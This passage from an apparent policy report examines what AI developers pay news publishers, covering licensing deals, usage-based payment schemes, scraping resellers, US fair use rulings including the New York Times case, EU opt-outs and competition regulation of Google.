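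### Events after training

All of these experiments use text about the past. Even the Reuters questions are about events that other pages in the training collection could have described, so they do not test what a model lacks after its knowledge cutoff.

Removing old news from pretraining data may do little harm to a model, but a chatbot without access to current news fails on questions about current events. This difference is consistent with developers' growing interest in grounding.

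The tests also rarely measure what makes reporting expensive. A multiple-choice question has an answer that someone already knows, and a model gets the same mark whether it learned that answer from the reporter who found the documents or from a site that rewrote the story. An ablation on old text can't measure the loss of an investigation that a newspaper never carried out, because there is no article to remove.

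## Licensing deals: what AI companies pay for news

The AI market has no standard price for news. One data company lists scraped articles at a quarter of a cent each, News Corp reportedly gets about $50 million a year from a single developer, and most publishers get nothing. If news were a commodity, AI companies would pay every seller about the same price for it.

Publishers and AI companies seldom disclose the terms of their deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled what was known about 24 data deals up to 2025. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) gives reported sums for several later deals. The Times's contract with Amazon covers more uses than most, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) has the best summary of the Associated Press's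 (AP) deals with several developers.

| Publisher and AI company | Date | Sum | What the deal covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI | 2023 | No figure | Archive | Ehsan |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years (reported) | Archive and other articles | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year (reported) | Magazine and website archives | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
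| AP and Google | January 2025 | No figure | Grounding: a real-time feed for the Gemini chatbot | Ehsan |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year (reported) | Training, and display of summaries and short extracts | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas; Tobitt |
| News Corp and Meta | By October 2026 | Up to $50 million a year (reported) | Use in Meta's AI products | Tobitt |
| Times of India group and OpenAI | By October 2026 | About $5 million a year (reported) | Not specified | Tobitt |
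| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | By October 2026 | About $3 million a year (reported) | Not specified | Tobitt |
| AP and Anthropic | November 2026 | No figure | Grounding and display: election-night polling data | Ehsan |

These sums are not strictly comparable. News Corp's $50 million from Meta is a maximum, while Dotdash Meredith's $16 million is a minimum with a variable payment on top. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own software, which presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that a publisher that builds its systems on such credits will find it harder to leave.

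Even the large fees are small next to the cost of reporting. Even if none of Amazon's fee is for the archive, it pays $40–50 for each new work the Times produces, about 1 percent of the average cost of around $4,000. The Times would need 80 to 100 buyers on the same terms to cover its spending.

But the Times also has subscribers and advertisers, and supplying a licence costs it almost nothing. The Media Copilot reports that Rob Kelly, who keeps the record of 99 deals, calls this income "gravy". News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI is about half a percent of its revenue, but Kelly thinks it may exceed the profit of most of the company's publications.

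### What a fee pays for

OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp ten times as much as the Times of India group, partly because News Corp is larger. It owns The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and many Australian newspapers, and a developer gets them all with one contract. OpenAI probably also earns more from a typical American user than from an Indian one. Language can raise or lower a fee, since a publisher in a less widely spoken language has fewer substitutes but also serves fewer of the developer's users.

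Speed and exclusive information also seem to matter, and AP's contract with Anthropic is the best example. In August 2026, media executives said Anthropic had no plans to license publishers' work because it believed US law already let it use the work. Three months later it paid AP for polling data on the night of the midterm elections. Anthropic could have waited for other outlets to repeat the numbers, but by then its users would have looked elsewhere.

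AP also sells election data to OpenAI under an agreement that runs through 2029, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI, AP Political Data-Licensing Deal Signals Possible New Service*. Unlike a live feed of data that AP has gathered itself, an agency's ordinary reports are close to a commodity, because its customers publish them everywhere within minutes.

Competitors also can't supply a publisher's well-known name. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, credited AP for the polling data, which may have made its answers more believable. A well-known name should raise the price of displaying news but not of training on it, because users never see which articles a model learned from.

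Some fees also pay to settle or avoid lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, so any payment would cover both its articles and its legal claims. Publishers that have not sued can also charge for the risk of a lawsuit.

Someone who knows only the fee cannot tell how much of it pays for each of these things. Suppose a developer pays publisher A $10 million, of which $2 million is for exclusive reporting, $3 million for the name and $5 million for a promise not to sue. It pays publisher B $5 million, of which $4 million is for exclusive reporting and $1 million for the name. Judging by the total fees, A's journalism appears to be worth twice as much as B's, although the developer paid twice as much for B's exclusive reporting as for A's. The table has only six sums, too few to separate the effects of size, exclusivity, speed, language,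 brand and legal risk.

OpenAI has contracts with two Indian newspaper groups that both cover national politics. If their reports were perfect substitutes, OpenAI would have had little reason to pay the second group after signing the first, yet it reportedly pays that group about $3 million a year. This is some evidence against the strict commodity argument, although the second contract may also have removed a legal risk.

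Meta and OpenAI have different products, but each reportedly pays the same publisher, News Corp, around $50 million a year. News Corp may have based its asking price for the second contract on the first. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the OpenAI deal as exclusive and say that exclusivity raises prices, but the exclusivity, whatever it covered, did not prevent News Corp from selling to Meta.

OpenAI agreed to pay Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year. The company publishes Allrecipes and other websites of practical advice, which have many competitors. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports the media analyst Brian Morrissey's argument that AI needs only one enchilada recipe, however good the others are. The deal is therefore hard to explain if developers pay only for what they can't get elsewhere. OpenAI may have wanted a large, tidy archive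 from one seller, or an early deal to show that it was willing to pay publishers.

Books come closer than news to having a commodity price. Microsoft pays $5,000 for each non-fiction title it licenses from HarperCollins, whatever the book contains, and the author gets half. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a work to settle a claim by authors and book publishers. News has no standard rate per article, apart from the prices charged by companies that scrape it.

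### Publishers without a deal

The publishers in the table are not typical. AI companies have committed roughly $3 billion to about 50 publisher deals since 2023, mostly with a few dozen global brands, according to one count cited in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026). That is an average of about $60 million per deal. If those deals went to 50 publishers in a market of 1,000, the average across the market would be $3 million per publisher, but most would get nothing.

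Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian lifestyle site Man of Many, thinks publishers' boards have mistaken News Corp's deal for the going rate. He estimates that a mid-sized independent publisher could expect a few hundred thousand dollars a year at best, and says "the AI labs aren't calling". Kelly also thinks medium-sized publishers do worst. Large publishers can afford lawyers and small ones mainly want readers to find them, but those in the middle have neither advantage.

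OpenAI has signed only about 20 publishers. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more. India is an exception, but the commodity argument predicts the general pattern, since one broad supplier is enough. The argument does not explain why the chosen supplier is paid so much, because competition for the contract should keep the fee low.

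A publisher may have no licensing deal even if its articles are valuable. The developer may already have taken them, the contract might cost more to negotiate than it would be worth, or the publisher may have refused an offer. The Times has no licence with OpenAI because it is suing for, among other things, what it considers a fair price. Dotdash Meredith does have a deal with OpenAI, but few people would conclude that its recipes are worth more than the Times's reporting.

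A publisher can also license its articles to one developer and not another. USA Today Co., which owns more than 200 local publications, joined Perplexity's publisher programme in July 2025 and Microsoft's marketplace that October, according to Digiday. After Meta signed deals with publishers in December 2025, USA Today Co. reported "notable" AI licensing revenue for the first time (Digiday, *Media Briefing*). It had no deal with OpenAI, which it sued in autumn 2026. A fair test of the commodity argument would therefore list every pair of publisher and developer, including those with no contract, and record who refused and why.

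### From training rights to access for answers

The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted training as the main emphasis in about 40 to 50 percent of deals, and use in answers was catching up. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because a contract can include training without emphasising it. But a shift towards answers fits the results of the training experiments.

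Google has been unusually explicit about what it will pay for. Roxanne Carter, who leads its policy work on AI, copyright and news, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026 that Google should not have to license text that is freely available on the web to train on it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said it would pay for access to archives, specialised datasets, material that is not on the open web, and work that its owner has opted out of training.

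Under this policy, the price of an article depends on where the publisher puts it. If two newspapers run equally good investigations, Google might pay to train on the one behind a paywall but not the one on an open page. If open websites then repeat the paywalled findings, Google has less reason to pay for either. So the policy most helps publishers with large offline archives or material too detailed for others to rewrite.

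Google does pay for some training material. Carter said the company had made deals with the publisher Bloomsbury and with Imperial so that its models would include British content. The committee's chair was not satisfied and asked why smaller companies would pay for training if Google would not.

According to Digiday's *The Rundown*, Google also holds that an AI answer may call for payment if it names or links to a publisher, but does not involve copyright if it does neither. This gives developers a reason to leave out the credit and use the same facts for free. The publisher would then lose both the fee and any visits from the link.

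Google's contracts reflect the move towards access. *Google IP boss* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Google announced payments to The Guardian, Der Spiegel, The Washington Post and others for "extended display rights" and for delivering articles directly to its software. Google did not call these agreements licences. The Financial Times joined Google AI pilots in February 2026, and CNN and the British publisher Reach had signed by October.

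By June 2026, Google was reportedly asking publishers for broader rights that would include training its models, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). A company can believe it needs no permission to train on news and still want it in writing in case a court disagrees. If Google gets training rights in a contract that is mainly about display, the fee will not show what the training rights were worth.

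### Payment by use

Under a fixed annual fee, the developer pays the same amount whether its chatbot uses an article once or a million times. Under usage payments, the publisher earns more when its work appears in more answers, but bears the risk that nobody asks about the subjects it covers. Its earnings also depend on what counts as a use and who sets the rate.

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system lets publishers set their own price for each page that an AI company's crawler requests, and the crawler gets the page only if the company pays. Amazon's cloud business runs a similar system. Mobius and colleagues point out that these systems don't help publishers work out what their content is worth. If ten outlets have the same election result, the AI company can buy it from the cheapest.

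Payment per crawl also doesn't rise when a developer reuses a page. Suppose a publisher charges 1 cent for a page and the developer keeps a copy that it uses in 10,000 answers. The publisher still gets 1 cent, unless its terms forbid storage and it can detect a breach. The publisher therefore has to set a price per crawl that allows for answers it can't see.

Microsoft is instead trying to pay publishers for the use of their work in AI answers. Its Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, promises payment for "delivered value", with AP, Condé Nast, Vox Media and USA Today Co. among the first sellers. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was to be the first buyer, according to CJR, and Microsoft has since begun adding Yahoo as another. Mobius and colleagues note that the announcement doesn't specify how Microsoft will turn usage into money. Because Microsoft both runs the market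 and buys from it, publishers have good reason to want to check its measurements.

Perplexity pays publishers based on how often people open their articles in its browser, see them in AI search results or have its software agent use them. According to Digiday, the News/Media Alliance has negotiated a template agreement that lets its members license their work to the start-up Bria and be paid based on how often that work is used in answers. A template saves each publisher the cost of negotiating a contract, which matters most to small ones. But even a large share of revenue yields little if the product earns little. Man of Many's agreement with ProRata, another start-up, entitles it to half the revenue, but as far as Kelly knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

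In November 2026, Yahoo's answer service, Yahoo Scout, became the first commercial customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit run by publishers (Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). A single licence covers all of the more than 3,000 participating brands and publishers, according to 久遠 (2026), in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*.

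A publisher's share depends on how much of its content Yahoo uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which checking a fact earns less than displaying detailed election results with credit to AP. Unlike Google's distinction, this rule pays something even for uncredited use, so Yahoo can't avoid the fee by leaving out the publisher's name.

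Because the licence covers every member, Yahoo can't play members off against each other. It can still refuse the whole licence or use outlets that have not joined. The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could be worth 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. That seems very optimistic because the collective has one commercial customer and AI companies have committed only about $3 billion to publishers since 2023.

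### Paying for facts instead of articles

The market that Mobius and colleagues proposed in October 2026 would measure use in the most detail, because it would pay for each fact or comment in an answer. Their sample of answers about the war between Iran and the United States also provides some of the best evidence on how much publishers' coverage overlaps. An average of 35 publishers carried each cited fact, while fewer than six carried each cited piece of commentary. About 10 percent of the facts came from a single publisher, compared with 49 percent of the commentary. The war was heavily covered, so overlap is probably lower for most news.

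If the market splits 1 cent equally among the publishers of each item, an outlet gets about 0.03 cents for a typical fact and 0.18 cents for a typical comment. Opinion would earn about six times as much as hard news, even though Enders Analysis expected opinion to be worth less to developers. An equal split penalises reporters for finding facts that many other outlets repeat.

Paying only the first publisher fixes that problem but creates others. More than a third of the publishers that contributed to the answers would get nothing, so they would have little reason to join. The rule also relies on accurate publication times, which only a third of the pages from established outlets had. One specialist information site rose from 95th place to fourth under this rule, probably because the software misread its publication times.

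The number of articles the market compares matters even more. When Mobius and colleagues compared only the articles retrieved for a single answer, 86 percent of the cited items seemed to have just one publisher. Across all the articles they collected, only 27 percent did. A publisher that sees only the sources of one answer may think its facts are exclusive, while a developer with the larger index knows who else published them.

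### Coalitions and resellers

British publishers have begun to cooperate on the terms of AI deals. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. AP joined later, and in October more than 40 others signed up, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist.

SPUR wants common licensing standards so that technology companies can't dictate the terms. Shared definitions of crawling, display and training would make offers easier to compare, and could stop a developer from getting training rights through vague wording. But publishers would still negotiate separately. The Times has its own contract with Amazon, AP has one with Anthropic, and The Guardian and the Financial Times both work with Google. If one SPUR member refuses an offer, a developer can still go to another, so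 members would have little of the bargaining power they would have as a single seller.

Even a joint refusal to sell would give publishers little leverage if developers can buy the articles elsewhere. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web on a large scale and sell the results to AI developers, advertising agencies, investment firms and even publishers. Pachal cites an estimate that this business is worth about $1 billion, little of which reaches newsrooms. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reported that scraping rose 185 percent in a year.

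Bright Data lists scraped news at $250 per 100,000 records, or a quarter of a cent per article. At that rate, Man of Many's archive of more than 10,000 articles would sell for about $25, although it cost millions of dollars to produce. Purcell concludes that developers judge an archive by the price of the cheapest substitute rather than by its production cost or its value to a model.

A scraped copy is worth less to a developer than a licensed one because it comes without the copyright owner's permission and may be out of date. Suppose a reseller charges 1 for scraped copies of a set of articles, the developer expects the legal risk of using them to cost 3, and the publisher's own feed is worth 2 more because it is faster and more reliable. The developer will then pay the publisher up to 6, even if the articles are worth 50 to it. If the legal risk disappears, the limit falls to 3.

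Pachal sees the resellers' income as evidence that content is worth more than publishers' deals suggest. Customers are evidently willing to pay for fresh web pages, but they are also paying resellers to collect, clean and search pages from thousands of sites. That service would still be useful if any one newspaper were missing.

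## Courts and regulators: whether a publisher can refuse

An AI developer that can lawfully copy an article without permission has little reason to pay for it, however good it is. Suppose a newspaper's exclusive investigation is worth 50 to a developer. If the developer can lawfully copy it without permission, the newspaper can charge only for extras such as a live feed or access to pages behind a paywall. If copying needs permission, the developer must go without the article unless the two reach a deal, so the newspaper can ask for up to 50.

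A permission rule helps publishers less when their articles are replaceable, unless a developer has already copied them. Ten outlets that report the same election result will still undercut each other to sell the next report. But a developer that unlawfully copied all ten reports may owe damages to each outlet. The outlets don't compete over these claims, because if one settles for a low sum, the other nine can still pursue theirs.

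### Who owns the facts

In the United States, a newspaper can own the wording of its reports but not the facts in them. *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to recognising a right in facts. The International News Service took AP's war news from bulletin boards and early editions on the east coast and sent it, sometimes reworded, to its own customers. The Court agreed that nobody could own the news itself, but it let AP stop a direct competitor from selling that news while it was fresh. Such a rule would help an outlet whose exclusives appear on other sites within half an hour.

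The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Feist wanted to publish a telephone directory for a large area of Kansas and asked 11 telephone companies to license their listings. Ten agreed and Rural refused, so Feist copied Rural's listings anyway. The Court allowed it because copyright protects originality, not effort. Rural's listings were exclusive, since it was their only source, but refusing to license them earned it nothing.

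The 1918 rule survives in New York as the narrow "hot news" claim. A publisher must show at least that its facts are valuable because they are fresh, that the defendant is free-riding, and that this threatens the existence of its product. The Times and the owners of the New York Daily News brought this claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York (2025) dismissed it. Many of the publishers' examples were requests for a particular article by title, and most of the answers repeated that title, so the chatbots were not presenting the news as their own. Other examples did not show that the chatbots had taken the news while it was fresh.

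Crediting a publisher therefore protects a developer against a hot news claim, though Google's position is that it may also be a reason to pay the publisher. A developer whose chatbot repeated an exclusive within minutes, without credit, would be easier to sue. But the Times would struggle to show that its existence was at risk, because it has more subscribers than ever.

Software usually has to copy a whole article, including its wording, to extract the facts. The main American cases are about whether that copying needs permission.

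### Market harm in the 2025 rulings

Fair use in US copyright law allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to allow a use that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, and two days later Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Neither ruling binds Judge Stein in New York.

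Both judges refused to count lost licence fees as harm. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but said copyright law does not entitle authors to it. Chhabria called the plaintiffs' argument circular because any copier could in theory have paid for a licence, so copyright owners would always win on this point if the missing fee counted. On this view, the licensing deals publishers have signed do not prove that unpaid training harms them.

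The deals may matter more for grounding than for training, because Chhabria's rule covers fees for transformative uses, and a court might decide that an answer about today's news has the same purpose as the article behind it. In 2018 the appeals court that covers New York ruled against TVEyes, which let clients watch Fox News clips, partly because Fox had lost licensing revenue. Alsup said that case differed from training because Fox was already licensing a right that the law reserved to it.

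The judges disagreed about market dilution, the harm that authors suffer when a model floods the market with competing works that don't infringe copyright. Alsup compared the argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this harm would often be enough for copyright owners to win, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* presented almost no evidence of it.

Chhabria also singled out news, writing that a model able to report the day's news correctly could "greatly harm the print news market". Readers want a news article to be clear, accurate and concise, and may care less than novel readers whether a person wrote it. This is close to the argument that news is a commodity, but here it helps publishers, because they can claim more harm when their articles are easier to replace with machine-written ones.

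However, Chhabria's test compares a model trained on the copyrighted works with one trained without them, as an ablation experiment does. Existing experiments are unfavorable to publishers. FlexOlmo wrote news almost as well before extra training on news as after, so training on news may add little to dilution. Chhabria's example fits grounding better, since a model can't report today's events without current pages.

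The authors argued that Anthropic had no need to copy their books because it could have trained on others, or on none. Alsup agreed that copying needs a stronger justification when the copier could have done without a particular work. But he reasoned that because a model needs so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

Publishers are now making a similar argument against OpenAI and Microsoft. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their October brief, in which they say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news to generalise. The publishers conclude that the companies had no justification for copying it. This may be good legal strategy, but it badly undermines their efforts to sell news as training data. If the publishers win on this point, they may collect damages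 for past copying and then find that developers would rather leave news out of future training than pay for it.

Developers also have to get their copies lawfully. Alsup held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use, which led to the settlement of about $3,000 a work. Anthropic had argued that one missed sale was too small to matter. Alsup replied that courts must consider what would happen if the law allowed such copying generally, a test closer to collective value than marginal value.

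### The New York Times case in late 2026

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Stein is now hearing its case together with those of the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, and with lawsuits by authors. In September 2026 both sides asked him to rule without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November but had not decided the fair use question by 11 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined a brief supporting the publishers.

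The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft copied their articles to collect training data, train models, ground answers and produce text. Their claims cover 10.8 million works, of which their experts say 6.3 million were used in training, according to PPC Land. For now, the publishers seek a ruling on grounding against Microsoft alone, because a dispute over sanctions against OpenAI is unresolved. OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to rule that its grounding is lawful.

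OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies heavily on the 2015 Google Books case, in which the appeals court for New York allowed Google to scan whole books and show snippets of them. The court recognised that an author might lose a sale when a snippet gives a reader a historical fact, but said such losses generally don't count because nobody owns the fact. Judge Stein has to follow that decision where it applies. If it covers news, a chatbot that tells someone who won the election causes no harm that counts under copyright law, even if that person then doesn't read the newspapers' reports.

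Chhabria thought Google Books was different from model training because Google's search tool would work equally well on books full of gibberish, while training a language model requires well-written text. Under this reasoning, a developer that trains on a newspaper benefits from its writing as well as its facts.

Both sides also have evidence on harm. OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. An economist working for OpenAI found no drop in visits to the publishers' sites among people who started using ChatGPT. The publishers cite internal Microsoft records showing that its Copilot chatbot sends fewer clicks to their sites than ordinary Bing search does. They also calculate that generating a million news articles by machine would cost about $6,800, and point to an operation with four employees that runs 200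 machine-written publications (PPC Land).

OpenAI also points to the Times's growing revenue, but this is weak evidence because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The economist's study is more relevant because it follows individual users. OpenAI says the publishers have no comparable analysis showing that ChatGPT reduced their traffic. The lack of one could hurt their case, since the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence. The publishers reply that the companies must prove there was no harm.

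Stein could treat training and grounding differently. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Under such a ruling, publishers could charge for the use of their articles in answers, but would have little to sell for training except access to closed archives. A developer could still avoid some of the payments for answers by rewriting articles more thoroughly. The United States (2026) has sided with OpenAI, warning that too narrow a view of fair use would slow scientific and creative progress.

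The minimum damages would depend on whether Stein counts each article or each newspaper issue as one work. The publishers have asked him to count articles. US law allows damages of at least $750 for most infringed works that their owners registered in time. If he counted articles and all 6.3 million qualified, the minimum would be $4.7 billion, more than AI companies have committed to publisher deals since 2023. If he counted issues, and each contained 100 of the articles, it would be about $47 million.

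Publishers would probably keep some bargaining power even if courts ruled in favour of both training and grounding, although PPC Land argues that such a ruling would remove it in every licensing negotiation. Meta won *Kadrey* in June 2025 and still signed deals with news publishers that December. A developer that wins in court may still want fast, reliable access and the right to show a publisher's text, but it would no longer pay to avoid a lawsuit.

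Other cases may settle how closely an answer can follow an article. Stein has ruled that two texts are not similar enough to infringe if they share only facts and ideas. In a lawsuit by news publishers against the AI company Cohere, another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, refused in November 2025 to dismiss claims over detailed summaries, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries copied the articles' structure and style as well as their facts. The two rulings are compatible. Under them, anyone can repeat the bare election result, but a distinctive account of how the mayor won has some protection.

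### Opt-outs in Europe

The EU lets companies copy works for AI unless the copyright owner objects. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in text or data. For works on the open web, owners should opt out in a form that software can read. Under Article 3, universities and other research organisations can mine works for scientific research even if the owner has opted out.

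A publisher that does nothing therefore gives its articles away, much as publishers did with Google News. A publisher that opts out can ask for a fee, but it negotiates alone. If nine of the ten outlets that reported an election result opt out, a developer can still train on the tenth. The rule helps most when an outlet has something the others lack, or when nearly all outlets opt out together.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers the training of generative models at all. A Hungarian court raised this in 2025 in *Like Company v. Google*, a case it referred to the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a news publisher, had sued over an answer from Google's chatbot that summarised its article about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked:

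- whether a chatbot communicates a press article to the public when its answer contains text partly identical to the article, in a passage long enough for the press publishers' right to apply
- whether training a model involves reproducing the works it learns from
- if so, whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers that reproduction
- whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's request leads it to repeat part of an article

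The questions about training affect the price of archives. If the exception does not apply, a developer needs permission even from publishers that never opted out. The questions about chatbot answers affect the price of current articles, but only where the chatbot repeats enough of the wording. No ruling on these questions would give a publisher ownership of the facts it reports, such as someone's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

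In part of its American case, OpenAI argues for a rule similar to Europe's. It says publishers who knew about its browsing software and did nothing gave implied permission. OpenAI announced the software in March 2023 and explained how to block it with robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper took almost a year to block the software. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing (PayAuthors).

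### Competition authorities and Google

A legal right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that would lose its visits from Google Search by exercising it. French, British and EU authorities have treated this as a competition problem.

France acted first, in its long dispute with Google over payments to publishers. In March 2024 its competition authority found that Google had used press articles to train the model behind its chatbot, then called Bard, without telling publishers or the authority. Until September 2023, Google also gave publishers no way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in its other services. The authority fined Google €250 million, partly for these failings, but left open whether the press publishers' right covers AI training.

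The European Commission opened a wider investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up access to Search. Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, had made a similar complaint in a US competition lawsuit that September.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has designated Google as having a strategic position in search, so it can set rules for the company without proving that Google broke the law. It proposed giving publishers a separate right to refuse AI summaries, though such a right does not oblige Google to make them an offer. It followed the proposal with formal requirements in June 2026.

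Singh and Scott Morton argue that competition law should secure publishers' control over the use of their articles for AI, because Google's power in search lets it obtain them without paying. ICLE, the law-and-economics centre, argues that the question should be settled under copyright law. One argument for ICLE's view is that copyright law already balances payment for writers against the free use of facts. If a competition authority made Google honour every refusal, publishers could gain control over uses that copyright law is designed to leave free, and the requirement would bind only Google.

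But copyright alone does not deal with Google's power. In the earlier example, an outlet's exclusive reporting added 2 to the value of Google's AI answers, while visits from Search were worth 10 to the outlet. Suppose the reporting is also worth 2 to a developer without a search engine, and the outlet keeps its pages open to everyone.

| Rule | Most the outlet can ask of Google | Most it can ask of a developer without a search engine |
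|---|---|---|
| Neither rule below | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright requires permission | 0 | 2 |
| Google must let publishers refuse AI uses separately | 2 | 0 |
| Both rules | 2 | 2 |

Publishers need both rules to change before they can charge every developer. If only copyright changes, the outlet still gives Google permission for free so that it doesn't lose visits worth 10, and other developers can still take the reporting if only the competition rule changes.

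### Copies that a refusal does not reach

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers can't recall the copies they have already made. Common Crawl's archives are the largest such collection, and developers that have downloaded them no longer need to visit the publisher's site. According to PPC Land, the publishers suing OpenAI say that they never authorised the archives and that Common Crawl's terms require users to respect the terms of the sites it copied. The archives also contain paywalled articles, because some news sites send the full text and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers, and Common Crawl's software never runs that code.

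In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling unauthorised use of Alliance members' articles. Removing every article from Common Crawl would not delete copies developers already have or change models they have already trained. Future crawls matter more for a publisher's bargaining power, because developers need recent text.

Copies also reach developers under licences meant for other purposes. OpenAI got its collection of 1.8 million Times articles from a body that distributes language data for research, under terms that limited its use to non-commercial education, research and technology development. Other websites also republish articles, which is why text from the Times stayed common in Fan and colleagues' training data after they removed the newspaper's own site.

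For current articles, a publisher's choices depend on how each company divides work among its crawlers. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training, for search and for fetching pages in response to a user's question, so a publisher can refuse one use and allow another. Google's main crawler collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews. When the Commission opened its case, a publisher could keep its text out of the overviews by forbidding snippets, but it then also lost its snippets in ordinary results, a loss that Axel Springer could not tolerate in 2014.

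Even OpenAI's separate crawlers do not give publishers full control. Most of the grounding copies in the New York case were snippets that ChatGPT received from Bing, and Microsoft's crawler builds Bing's index. ChatGPT could still have received snippets from a newspaper that blocked every OpenAI crawler, unless the newspaper also restricted what Bing could show.
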